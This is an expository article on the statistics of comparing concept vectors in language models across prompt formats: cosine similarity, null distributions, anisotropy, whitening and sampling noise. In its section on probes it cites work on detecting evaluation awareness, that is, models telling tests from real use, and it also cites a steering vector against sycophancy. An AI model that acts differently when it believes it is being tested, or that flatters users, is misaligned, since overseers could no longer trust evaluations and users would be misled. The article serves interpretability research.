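# Interpreting cosine similarity between concept vectors extracted from different prompt formats

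## Concept vectors, prompt formats and the inference from a low cosine

A concept vector is a list of numbers that researchers compute from a language model's internal activity to represent a concept, such as "antonym" or "honesty". They can use it to detect the concept in text the model is processing, or to push the model's output towards the concept. Vectors for the same concept do not always match when they are computed from different kinds of prompt. Researchers usually measure the match with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Some published comparisons report values near zero, but these do not necessarily mean that the model has no single, general version of the concept.

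### Hidden states, layers and attention heads

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It works through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position it holds a vector of *d* numbers, the hidden state, and in current models *d* is usually in the thousands. Each layer adds something to the hidden state below it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at the last token of a prompt as

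$$\mathbf{h}_\ell = \mathbf{h}_{\ell-1} + \mathbf{m}_\ell + \sum_j \mathbf{a}_{\ell j}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{m}_\ell$ is the output of a small network that works on one position at a time, and $\mathbf{a}_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head *j*, one of the components that move information between token positions. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, has 28 layers with 16 heads each, or 448 heads in total. Looking for a concept in such a model requires choosing a layer, a position and sometimes a set of heads. The last token is a common choice of position because the model predicts the next token from there.

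### One task in two formats

A prompt format is the surface form of a task, which can change while the task stays the same. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave Llama and Qwen models the antonym task in open-ended and multiple-choice formats. The open-ended prompts contain five solved examples before the query, and the multiple-choice prompts contain three.

| | Open-ended | Multiple-choice |
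|---|---|---|
| A solved example | stationary → moving | spherical: (a) unconstitutional, (b) flat, (c) demand, (d) healthy → (b) |
| The query | hairy → ? | minute: (a) conservative, (b) hour, (c) retail, (d) awake → ? |
| Last token of the prompt | a colon | an opening bracket |
| Correct continuation | an antonym, such as "bald" | the letter "b" |

The relation between word and answer is the same in both columns, but almost everything else differs, including the kind of token the model must produce next. The task the model actually performs may differ too. Opiełka and colleagues drew the wrong options at random from the answers to other antonym questions, so a model could often find the right one by picking the word closest in topic to the query, without using oppositeness.

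### Two ways to extract a vector

The simpler recipe is the difference of means. Take a set $P^+$ of prompts with the concept and a set $P^-$ without it, record a hidden state for each prompt, and subtract the averages:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{|P^+|}\sum_{p \in P^+} \mathbf{h}_\ell(p) \; - \; \frac{1}{|P^-|}\sum_{p \in P^-} \mathbf{h}_\ell(p)$$

For "antonym", $P^-$ might hold prompts with the same layout but randomly paired words. The formula doesn't specify where to read the hidden state, and researchers do this differently. In contrastive activation addition, a common version of the recipe, each prompt is a question with options (A) and (B), and researchers read the hidden state at the option letter, as *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) describes. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) instead averages hidden states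 over all the tokens of a short story after the first fifty. It also points out that the choice of $P^-$ helps define the direction, so the same concept contrasted with a different opposite can give a different vector.

A function vector comes from attention heads and applies to tasks that a prompt conveys by examples. Todd and colleagues begin by averaging each head's output at the last token over prompts for task *t* that the model answers correctly, which gives $\bar{\mathbf{a}}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$. Next they scramble the examples, so that inputs no longer go with their outputs, and run the model on the scrambled prompt $\tilde p$ while overwriting a single head's output with its average. The resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer *y* is the head's causal indirect effect:

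$$\mathrm{CIE}(\mathbf{a}_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid \mathbf{a}_{\ell j} := \bar{\mathbf{a}}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

where $f(p)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to *y* after prompt *p*. The heads with the largest effect, averaged over prompts and tasks, make up a set $\mathcal{A}$, and the function vector is the sum of their average outputs:

$$\mathbf{v}_t = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{\mathbf{a}}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

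For GPT-J, $\mathcal{A}$ contains 10 of the 448 heads. When the prompt contained only the query word and no examples, adding $\mathbf{v}_t$ to the hidden state about a third of the way up the model raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%.

If both sets of prompts in a difference of means are multiple-choice, the subtraction cancels whatever is constant across multiple-choice prompts. A function vector is computed without subtraction, and the scrambled prompts are used only to choose the heads. The vector therefore keeps anything those heads output for every multiple-choice prompt, regardless of the concept. This makes a low cosine between two function vectors from different formats less surprising than the same value between two difference-of-means vectors.

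### Cosine similarity, with an example in three dimensions

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

Suppose a model had only three dimensions. The first represents "antonym" in any format, the second represents something that only open-ended prompts produce, and the third represents something that only multiple-choice prompts produce. Extraction gives **u** = (1, 3, 0) from the open-ended prompts and **v** = (1, 0, 3) from the multiple-choice prompts. The dot product is 1 and each vector has length √10, so the cosine is 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees, even though both vectors have the same antonym component, (1, 0, 0).

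That part is the shared component. The remainders, (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), are format-specific components. If the shared component has length *s*, each format-specific component has length *f*, and all of them are at right angles, then

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{s^2}{s^2+f^2}$$

The cosine is 0.5 when *f* equals *s*, 0.1 when *f* is three times *s*, and about 0.01 when *f* is ten times *s*. Under these assumptions, the cosine is the share of each vector's squared length that comes from the shared component. This no longer holds if the components are not all at right angles. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) have the same first coordinate, but their cosine is zero.

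### Why the comparison matters in practice

Many people build a vector from prompts in one format and use it on prompts in another. A steering vector is a concept vector added to a model's hidden states to change what the model writes. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept in the hidden states. Multiple-choice questions are convenient for building both because scoring is automatic, but users mostly write free text. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that evaluations of contrastive activation addition cover both multiple-choice and open-ended prompts.

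Steering can go wrong when the vector has encoded the prompt format. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected, with those labels on options A, B and C. They then reassigned the letters so that A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal". Steering still shifted the model toward the original letters, by 3.00 on a log-likelihood scale, and away from the intended labels, by 0.33. On a different set of social judgements, however, the effect followed the meaning more than the letter.

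Probes have a similar weakness. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe to tell test prompts from ordinary use, using benchmark questions as the tests and chat messages as the ordinary use. When chat messages were rewritten in benchmark format, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. A second probe, trained on both classes in both formats, mislabelled 7.2% of them. The hidden states evidently held information that the first probe had not used. However, all the conversational "test" prompts came from one dialogue dataset, so the second probe may partly have learned to recognise that dataset.

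### The inference, premise by premise

A low cosine across formats looks like a warning of such failures, and it may be one. The inference under examination goes further, to a claim about what the model contains:

1. If the model had a format-invariant concept, one direction in its hidden states would represent it.
2. Extraction would recover that direction from open-ended and from multiple-choice prompts.
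3. The two extracted vectors would therefore have a high cosine.
4. The measured cosine is near zero.
5. So the model has no format-invariant concept.

A format-invariant concept is a representation that the model forms in the same way whatever the prompt format. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) write this condition as $f(t(x)) = f(x)$ for every transformation *t* of the input that preserves the concept's meaning, such as a change of language or format. A whole hidden state cannot be expected to meet the condition, because the model has to represent the format somewhere to answer with a letter in one format and a word in another. The condition therefore makes sense only for some part of the model, and an inference from a low cosine has to be about that part.

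Published papers make versions of this argument. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compares probes for truthfulness trained on different tasks, reports that most pairs have a cosine below 0.5, and concludes that the model has no universal truth signal, though it grants that the cosine is a coarse measure. Calling values just under 0.5 near-orthogonal overstates the difference, because in the simple case above, a cosine of 0.5 means that half of each vector's squared length is shared. Opiełka and colleagues make a narrower argument from their finding that function vectors for the same concept are nearly orthogonal across formats. They reason that a shared concept should raise the cosine, so these function vectors give no linear access to a concept that holds in every format.

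The assumption of a single direction is a form of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. One counterexample to the strong version is that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. Researchers can also miss a direction by probing for the wrong feature. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%.

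The second premise, that extraction finds the direction if it exists, is probably the weakest. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors that different methods produced for the same setting, so a change of task cannot explain any gap. Two difference-of-means recipes gave nearly orthogonal vectors on Qwen-3.5 9B, with a cosine of −0.01. The cosine was 0.26 for the 4B version of Gemma-3 and reached 0.80 only for the 12B version. Vectors found by optimisation had cosines of at most 0.04 in absolute value with the difference-of-means vectors on all three models, yet had comparable effects on behaviour. If two methods can produce such different vectors within a single setting, a low cosine between vectors from different formats need not be due to the concept.

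Even a successful extraction gives a high cosine only if the vectors contain little besides the concept, as the three-dimensional example showed. The cosine also depends on the choice of coordinates. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the known result that an invertible matrix can transform the final hidden states without changing any output probability, provided the vectors that represent the output tokens are changed to compensate. Stretching the first axis of the example threefold would turn the vectors into (3, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 3) and raise their cosine from 0.1 to 0.5, yet with that compensation the model would behave identically. The result covers only the last layer. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the related point that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ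 in which representations they count as the same.

A cosine near zero needs to be compared with a baseline, since unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions also have cosines near zero. Some changes of format leave the cosine high. Scherbakov and colleagues extracted vectors for 1,036 concepts with five prompt templates and found average cosines between templates of roughly 0.90 to 0.98. However, their templates wrap the same story in different text, and they took the vectors only from the story's tokens, so the change is much milder than one from free answers to lettered options.

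Premises 1 to 3 imply a high cosine only when taken together. A near-zero cosine therefore shows that at least one of them is false, but not necessarily the premise that the concept exists.

### Three conclusions that a low cosine might support

Much of the confusion comes from running together three conclusions of very different strength:

1. The two vectors are not identical.
2. The two vectors have no shared component.
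3. The model has no format-invariant concept at any layer, position or head.

Two vectors with the same direction have a cosine of 1, so a value well below 1 means that the directions differ, provided that each format had enough prompts to estimate its vector reliably. This alone is useful to someone who planned to substitute one vector for the other without further tests.

A low cosine is weak evidence that the vectors have no shared component. When the components are at right angles, a low cosine limits how much of the vectors' squared length can be shared. When they are not, they can cancel, and the cosine sets no such limit. Even where the limit holds, length is a poor guide to importance. Gao and colleagues isolated a part of their steering vectors that held 15.4% of the squared length and found that it kept 96.3% of the effect on the option letters. Their result concerns letters rather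 than a shared concept, but a small shared component could have as large an effect.

A low cosine is very weak evidence that the model as a whole lacks a shared representation of a concept. The cosine compares two vectors from one layer and position, or from one small set of heads, and the model may represent the concept elsewhere or in a form that is not a direction. In the same models whose function vectors were nearly orthogonal, Opiełka and colleagues found other attention heads whose outputs grouped by concept across formats, and they concluded that language models do contain abstract concept representations. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared function vectors from worked examples with function vectors from written instructions for the same tasks. Only 4 to 7 of the top 20 heads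 were common to both in the Llama 3 models they focused on. They took this as evidence against a common representation in function vectors, but added that they could not prove that no common task representation exists, only that their methods had not identified one.

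## Why unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal, and which null to use

Two directions picked at random in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, so their cosine is close to zero. Interpreting a measured cosine therefore requires knowing how far from zero cosines fall by chance. The null distribution is the distribution of cosines expected if the two vectors had nothing relevant in common. Researchers have to choose what counts as relevant, and in one model discussed below, different choices gave null distributions whose widths differed by a factor of 40.

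### The cosine of two random directions

Suppose we fix one unit vector and draw a second uniformly from all directions in *d* dimensions. We can rotate the axes so that the fixed vector lies along the first one, which makes the cosine the first coordinate of the random vector. That coordinate is distributed symmetrically around 0, so its mean is 0. The squares of all *d* coordinates add up to 1 and have the same expected value, so each averages 1/*d*. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√*d*.

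Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the exact distribution of the angle. For the cosine *c*, it becomes

$$f(c) = \frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma((d-1)/2)}\,(1-c^2)^{(d-3)/2}, \qquad -1 \le c \le 1$$

In three dimensions this is flat, so every cosine is equally likely. In high dimensions the last factor is close to $e^{-dc^2/2}$, which is a normal curve with variance 1/*d*. Cai and colleagues also bound the chance of a large value, which falls exponentially as *d* grows:

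$$P(|c| \ge t) \le K\sqrt{d}\,(1-t^2)^{(d-2)/2}$$

They leave the constant *K* unspecified, so the standard bound $2e^{-dt^2/2}$ is handier for calculations.

| Dimensions *d* | Standard deviation 1/√*d* | Range holding 95% of chance cosines | A cosine of 0.10, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 0.026 | ±0.050 | 3.9 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | ±0.031 | 6.4 |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | ±0.022 | 9.1 |

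A cosine near zero is therefore consistent both with unrelated vectors and with vectors that share a small component. Suppose that *d* is 4,096 and the shared component is an eighth as long as each vector. If it is at right angles to the rest of each vector, it adds 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64 to the cosine, which is exactly one standard deviation of the cosine between random vectors and too little to notice.

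A cosine that looks negligible can also be far above chance. At *d* = 4,096, the probability that two random directions have a cosine of 0.10 or more in absolute value is below three in a billion, so a value that large indicates that the vectors share something. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, extracted difference-of-means vectors for the same concept from text and from images, a much larger change than switching prompt formats. In UniAR, a model that generates both text and images, the two happy–sad vectors had a cosine of 0.47, which is 30 standard deviations above zero. The paper describes the cosines in another model, Emu3.5, as close to zero for every concept except colour, but Emu3.5's happy–sad cosine of 0.09 was six standard deviations above zero.

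The threshold depends on *d* and on the number of comparisons. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* treats any cosine above 0.05 as more than three standard deviations from chance in models with 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions. This is correct at 4,096 dimensions, but at 2,560 a cosine of 0.05 is only 2.5 standard deviations from chance. Reporting the largest of many cosines requires a higher threshold still. For example, 100 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions form 4,950 pairs, and the largest cosine among them is typically about 0.057, based on the limit law that Cai and colleagues prove for the extremes.

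### Effective dimension

All of this assumes that every direction is equally likely, but hidden states vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most others, a property known as anisotropy. Two unrelated vectors that lie mostly within those few directions are less likely to be nearly orthogonal.

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let **x** and **y** be independent random vectors with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The eigenvalues of Σ are the variances along its principal directions. The trace, written tr, is the sum of the eigenvalues. The dot product of **x** and **y** has mean zero and variance tr(Σ²), and the squared length of each vector averages tr Σ. Dividing one by the square of the other gives

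$$\mathrm{Var}(\cos) \approx \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2} = \frac{1}{d_{\mathrm{eff}}}, \qquad d_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

The effective dimension $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ equals *d* when all directions have the same variance, and *k* when *k* directions share all the variance equally. A few high-variance directions can make it much smaller than *d* even if they hold less than half of the variance. For example, if ten of 4,096 directions held 45% of the variance in equal parts and the other 4,086 split the rest evenly, the effective dimension would be about 49.

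At an effective dimension of 50, the standard deviation of a chance cosine is 0.14. The cosine of 0.10 that was 6.4 standard deviations above chance is now only 0.7 above it, so it is not evidence that the vectors are related. The approximation gets worse when one or two directions dominate, because the lengths of the vectors then vary widely and the distribution is no longer normal. Simulating the null is then safer than counting standard deviations.

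Real concept vectors can lie almost entirely in a few high-variance directions. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, built a steering vector against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, in Qwen3-14B and measured its cosine with 320 random directions of several kinds. For directions drawn from the whole space, the standard deviation of the cosine was 0.014, as expected for a model with 5,120 dimensions. For directions drawn from the eight principal directions of the hidden states, it was 0.338. It would have been 1/√8, or 0.354, if the steering vector lay wholly within those eight directions, so the measured value implies that they contain roughly nine-tenths of its squared length.

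### A common mean

Hidden states also tend to share a large constant part. If every hidden state is the same vector **m** plus some variation around it, then two unrelated hidden states have a cosine of about

$$\frac{\lVert\mathbf{m}\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathbf{m}\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}$$

which can be close to 1. In the middle layers of UniAR, Zeng and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.75 between random text tokens, which means that the constant part had about three times the squared length of the variation. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, report an average of 0.997 for the final layer of GPT-2.

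This affects function vectors but not difference-of-means vectors, in which any constant cancels. Output that the attention heads produce for every prompt in both formats raises the cosine between two function vectors, and format-specific output lowers it. Subtracting a mean removes the constant part, but the choice of mean matters. Zeng and colleagues subtracted the midpoint between the average text state and the average image state. The average cosine between text and image tokens went from 0.65 to −0.17, because the midpoint necessarily leaves the two groups on opposite sides of the origin. Subtracting a single grand mean from function vectors from two formats would create the same spurious opposition, so each format needs its own mean, taken over many tasks.

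### Cosine depends on the inner product

The cosine uses the ordinary dot product, which gives every coordinate equal weight. Any symmetric matrix *M* with positive eigenvalues defines another inner product, and with it another cosine:

$$\cos_M(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}^\top M \mathbf{v}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{u}^\top M \mathbf{u}}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{v}^\top M \mathbf{v}}}$$

Stretching the first axis by a factor of 3, as in the previous section's three-dimensional example, is equivalent to leaving the vectors unchanged and giving the first coordinate a weight of 9 in *M*.

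Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied recommender models that learn one vector for each user and one for each item, and predict from the dot product of the two. Under one common training objective, multiplying a coordinate by some number in all user vectors and dividing it by the same number in all item vectors changes the cosines between items but not the predictions or the training loss. If the model has as many dimensions as items, some choice of scaling for each coordinate makes all the item vectors orthogonal to each other. Under a second objective, which penalises the two sets of vectors separately, the solution is unique up to rotation, so the cosines are well defined, but the paper leaves open whether they are the best measure of similarity.

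Language models have a similar freedom in their unembeddings, the vectors that turn the final hidden state into a score for each output token. Adding one fixed vector to all unembeddings raises every score by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, proved that the cosine between any two unembeddings can be made 1 or −1 without changing the probabilities. For instance, putting the origin halfway between the two vectors makes them exact opposites. Adding a fixed vector doesn't change the differences between unembeddings. Nielsen and Grivas (2026), in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, showed that the cosines between these differences determine which rankings of tokens a model can produce. Both results are about unembeddings and don't apply directly to hidden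 states, but they are another reason to prefer vectors built by subtraction.

The seriousness of this problem for hidden states is debatable. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) transformed the hidden layer of a classifier and adjusted the next layer to compensate. The predictions stayed the same, but about 28% of nearest neighbours by cosine changed. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026), a reply to Steck and colleagues, argued that the ambiguity disappears when all vectors have length 1. Hidden states don't meet that condition, but most language models rescale the hidden state to a standard length before each layer processes it. Rotating the hidden states is compatible with this step and leaves cosines unchanged, but stretching them is incompatible, so a stretched version of the model would no longer have the same architecture. The coordinates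 of a trained model are therefore less arbitrary than those of a recommender system, but that doesn't mean weighting every coordinate equally is the right way to measure whether two vectors represent the same concept.

### Whitening and the causal inner product

Whitening replaces the arbitrary weights with ones computed from data. It multiplies each vector by Σ^(−1/2), which is equivalent to setting *M* = Σ^(−1), so high-variance directions count for less and low-variance directions count for more. Whitened cosines stay the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, because Σ changes along with the vectors. This holds for vectors that researchers add to hidden states or compute by averaging hidden states. The weights of a linear probe transform the other way, so their invariant choice is *M* = Σ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses *M* = Σ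 for directions that read words out of hidden states, with Σ estimated from 114,688 positions in ordinary web text.

Whitening can change conclusions. Ono and colleagues applied it to a test that measures social bias using cosines between groups of words. Across 70 combinations of model and task, over 30% of the results gained or lost statistical significance, and the measured bias grew in some cases and shrank in others.

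Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a related measure for language models in 2023, the causal inner product. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely whatever the other's value, such as a word's language and the gender it refers to. A causal inner product makes the vectors for such concepts orthogonal. The one they use whitens the unembeddings by setting *M* to the inverse of their covariance matrix. For vectors made from final hidden states, the matching choice is the covariance matrix itself. This choice gives more weight to directions along which the unembeddings differ, and so to directions that affect the output.

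The objection to whitening is that it makes almost everything nearly orthogonal. It turns the covariance matrix into the identity, so the effective dimension becomes *d* and unrelated vectors from that population have cosines of about 1/√*d*. In Gemma-2B, the whitened vectors for joy and sadness are nearly orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories made up of random words are also nearly orthogonal. The problem is worst with few vectors. Whitening 50 concept vectors in 4,096 dimensions with the vectors' own mean and covariance gives every pair a cosine of exactly −1/49, whatever the concepts are.

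A near-zero cosine after whitening is thus even weaker evidence of separate concepts than a near-zero raw cosine. A high whitened cosine is still informative if Σ is estimated from far more hidden states than there are dimensions. With fewer hidden states, whitening mostly magnifies estimation error in the low-variance directions.

### Four nulls

Each null keeps some properties of the real vectors and randomises the rest. A cosine that clearly exceeds a null must come from a property that the null randomises.

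| Null | How to make one draw | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random vectors | Draw *d* independent normal numbers for each vector | Coincidence between arbitrary directions |
| Covariance-matched random vectors | Draw each vector from a normal distribution with the covariance of the hidden states in its format | Similarity that arises because hidden states vary mainly along a few directions |
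| Vectors from permuted labels | Shuffle which prompts count as having the concept, separately in each format, and extract both vectors again | Similarity that the prompts and the extraction method produce whatever the labels |
| Vectors for other concepts | Pair the vector for one concept in one format with the vector for a different concept in the other | Similarity common to all concepts |

The isotropic null needs no data, and for a plain cosine it needs no simulation either, because the standard deviation is 1/√*d*. If the analysis includes a fitting step, the random vectors need to go through it too. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained a transformer on the board game Othello and on a copy of the game with the same rules but scrambled move names. Probes for the board state had a cosine of about 0.03 between the two games, no different from chance. After the best-fitting rotation of one set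 of probes onto the other, the cosine was 0.98. The relevant baseline was 0.68, which random probes reached after the same fitting. Two sets of probes can therefore have a cosine at chance level even when their structure is almost identical except for a rotation.

Covariance-matched vectors are easy to make without computing a matrix. Take the hidden states for one format, subtract their mean, multiply each by its own random normal number and add them up. Do the same for the other format with fresh random numbers, then take the cosine. If the formats have covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, its standard deviation is roughly

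$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_1\;\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_2}}$$

Cosines under this null are small when the two formats vary along different directions, so a modest observed cosine is then stronger evidence that the concept vectors are related. The null is too strict if the concept accounts for much of the variance, because the random vectors will tend to point along it. Measuring the variance separately among prompts with the concept and prompts without it avoids this problem.

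Permuting labels keeps the actual prompts and the whole extraction procedure. *Representations in Motion* (2026) used this null to compare truth directions between a control and an experimental condition, shuffling the true/false labels within each system prompt and recomputing both directions 10,000 times. For difference-of-means vectors, it gives almost the same distribution as covariance matching on the same prompts, because the difference between the averages of two random groups has a covariance proportional to Σ. It also has the same weakness as covariance matching. Luo and colleagues used a variant for paired prompts, randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. The cosines between the resulting vectors and the real one had a standard deviation of 0.577, and 25.3% of them exceeded 0.5.

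The reason is that flipping signs changes how the pair differences add up but not the line along which they lie. If $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the difference for pair *i* and **u** is the unit vector along their average, Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation is about

$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{u})}{\mathrm{rms}_i(\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert)}$$

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more of them doesn't help. In their case *A* was 0.606. If two formats both had this value and shared the direction **u** but nothing else, the cosines between their randomised vectors would have a standard deviation of about 0.606², or 0.37. A real cosine of 0.5 would then look unremarkable precisely because the concept was strong and shared. Failing to beat this null is therefore poor evidence that the vectors are unrelated,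 while beating it is good evidence that they share something tied to the labels.

The two formats may still share something other than the concept. If the prompts without the concept contain randomly paired words, every concept vector will include a component for "these examples follow a rule". Permuting the labels destroys this component, but vectors for other concepts keep it, so only they can show that a similarity is specific to one concept. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) extracted directions for emotions from a speech model, using two groups of speakers with no one in common. The direction for "angry" in one group had a cosine of 0.65 with "angry" in the other, and 0.60 with "surprise". For "happy", the figures were 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with "surprise". These values would be highly significant under any isotropic null, yet very little of the similarity was specific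 to the emotion. Similarity to other concepts is therefore the null to use for the claim that two formats share a particular concept, and it provides a full test when several concepts are available in both formats.

For the three nulls that use simulation or reshuffling, the *p*-value is (*r* + 1)/(*R* + 1), where *R* is the number of draws and *r* is the number that reach the observed cosine. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) uses this formula with 2,000 random reassignments of words to image classes. Too few draws can make significance impossible. Luo and colleagues began with 100, so the smallest *p*-value they could have obtained after correcting for three comparisons was 3/101, or about 0.03, which is above their threshold of 0.01.

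Searching over layers calls for the same care. Someone who reports the layer with the highest cosine should also take the highest value over layers in each draw of the null, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that each draw must use the same permutation at every layer. It also suggests a rescaled score for comparing models whose nulls differ in width:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

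where *s* is the observed similarity and τ is the value that only a small share of null draws exceed. With a 5% share, a cosine of 0.10 scores 0.08 against the isotropic null at *d* = 4,096, and 0 against a null with an effective dimension of 50.

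## How much of a low cosine is sampling noise

The nulls in the previous section give a lower reference point, the cosines that unrelated vectors reach by chance. Interpreting a measured cosine also requires an upper reference point, the cosine expected if both formats shared exactly the same direction. This value is below 1 because each vector is estimated from a limited number of prompts and so contains random error. It can be close to 0 when the concept's signal is weak and there are few prompts.

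### The expected split-half cosine

The split-half cosine isolates sampling noise. It is the cosine between two vectors for the same concept and format, each computed from a different random half of the prompts. The concept, format and model are the same in both halves, so only sampling can bring the cosine below 1.

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) gives a formula for the expected cosine for difference-of-means vectors. Suppose there are two classes of *n* prompts each, one with the concept and one without it, and the hidden states in each class vary around their mean with variance σ² in every dimension. Let δ be the distance between the two true class means. The class separation ρ = δ/σ is then this distance in units of the standard deviation within a class.

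Each half contains *n*/2 prompts per class, so a class average has an error variance of 2σ²/*n* in each dimension, and the difference between two class averages has an error variance of 4σ²/*n*. The errors in the two halves are independent. On average they add nothing to the dot product, but they make both vectors longer:

$$E[\hat{\mathbf{r}}_a \cdot \hat{\mathbf{r}}_b] = \delta^2, \qquad E\lVert\hat{\mathbf{r}}_a\rVert^2 = \delta^2 + \frac{4d\sigma^2}{n}$$

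Dividing the first by the second gives

$$E[\cos(\hat{\mathbf{r}}_a, \hat{\mathbf{r}}_b)] \approx \frac{1}{1+4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

Two independent full samples, each with *n* prompts per class, have half the error variance of half-samples, so their expected cosine is 1/(1 + 2/κ). In simulations with κ between 0.77 and 627, Varshney found average split-half cosines within 0.0015 of the formula.

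If the variance differs across dimensions, the formula still holds with the total variance within a class, tr Σ, in place of *d*σ². Dividing ρ by √*d* gives the distance between the class means relative to the typical distance of a hidden state from its own class mean. This ratio is easier to picture than ρ and easier to compare across models.

### A strong contrast and a weak one

Varshney measured ρ in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using 256 harmful requests and 256 harmless instructions. Across six layers, ρ ranged from 33 to 61, which implies split-half cosines of 0.978 to 0.994. The cosines from actual splits were within 0.0008 of these predictions. The table compares two of the layers with an invented case in which the classes are much closer together.

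| | *n* | ρ | *d* | κ | Split-half cosine | Cosine of two full samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful/harmless, layer 12 | 256 | 32.9 | 1,536 | 180 | 0.978 | 0.989 |
| Harmful/harmless, layer 16 | 256 | 61.3 | 1,536 | 627 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| Weak contrast | 50 | 5 | 4,096 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Weak contrast, ten times the prompts | 500 | 5 | 4,096 | 3.05 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

In the third row, two estimates of the same direction have an expected cosine of only 0.13. Comparing that value with 1 would wrongly suggest that the two formats have almost nothing in common. A cosine of 0.13 is about eight standard deviations above the isotropic null for 4,096 dimensions, so it would be good evidence of a shared component. But if the true cosine between the formats were 0.1, the expected measured cosine would be 0.013, which is indistinguishable from chance.

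Which row is closer to a typical comparison of formats depends on the concept. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets and differed in topic, wording and harmfulness, which probably made ρ large. Antonym prompts and prompts with randomly paired words differ much less from each other. Two full samples have an expected cosine of 0.9 when κ is 18. Reaching that value takes 8 prompts per class at the separation in layer 16, but about 2,950 in the weak contrast.

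Estimating ρ from the data requires a correction, because sampling error also lengthens the measured vector. In the weak contrast, the true distance between the class means is 5σ, but the measured distance would be about 13.7σ. Using that figure would give a predicted split-half cosine of 0.37 instead of 0.07. Varshney's estimator subtracts the expected contribution of the noise from the squared length:

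$$\hat\delta^2 = \lVert\hat{\mathbf{r}}\rVert^2 - d\hat\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_+}+\frac{1}{n_-}\right)$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of prompts with and without the concept. When the separation is very small, the result can be negative. In simulations with a true ρ of 0.5, this happened 31% of the time.

### Why each format needs its own split-half cosine

Varshney studied quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Chhabra and Khalili (2025) had reported a cosine of 0.996 between a model's refusal directions before and after quantisation, but had not given the sample size, *n*. Without it, readers can't tell whether the 0.004 difference from 1 is sampling noise or a real change in direction.

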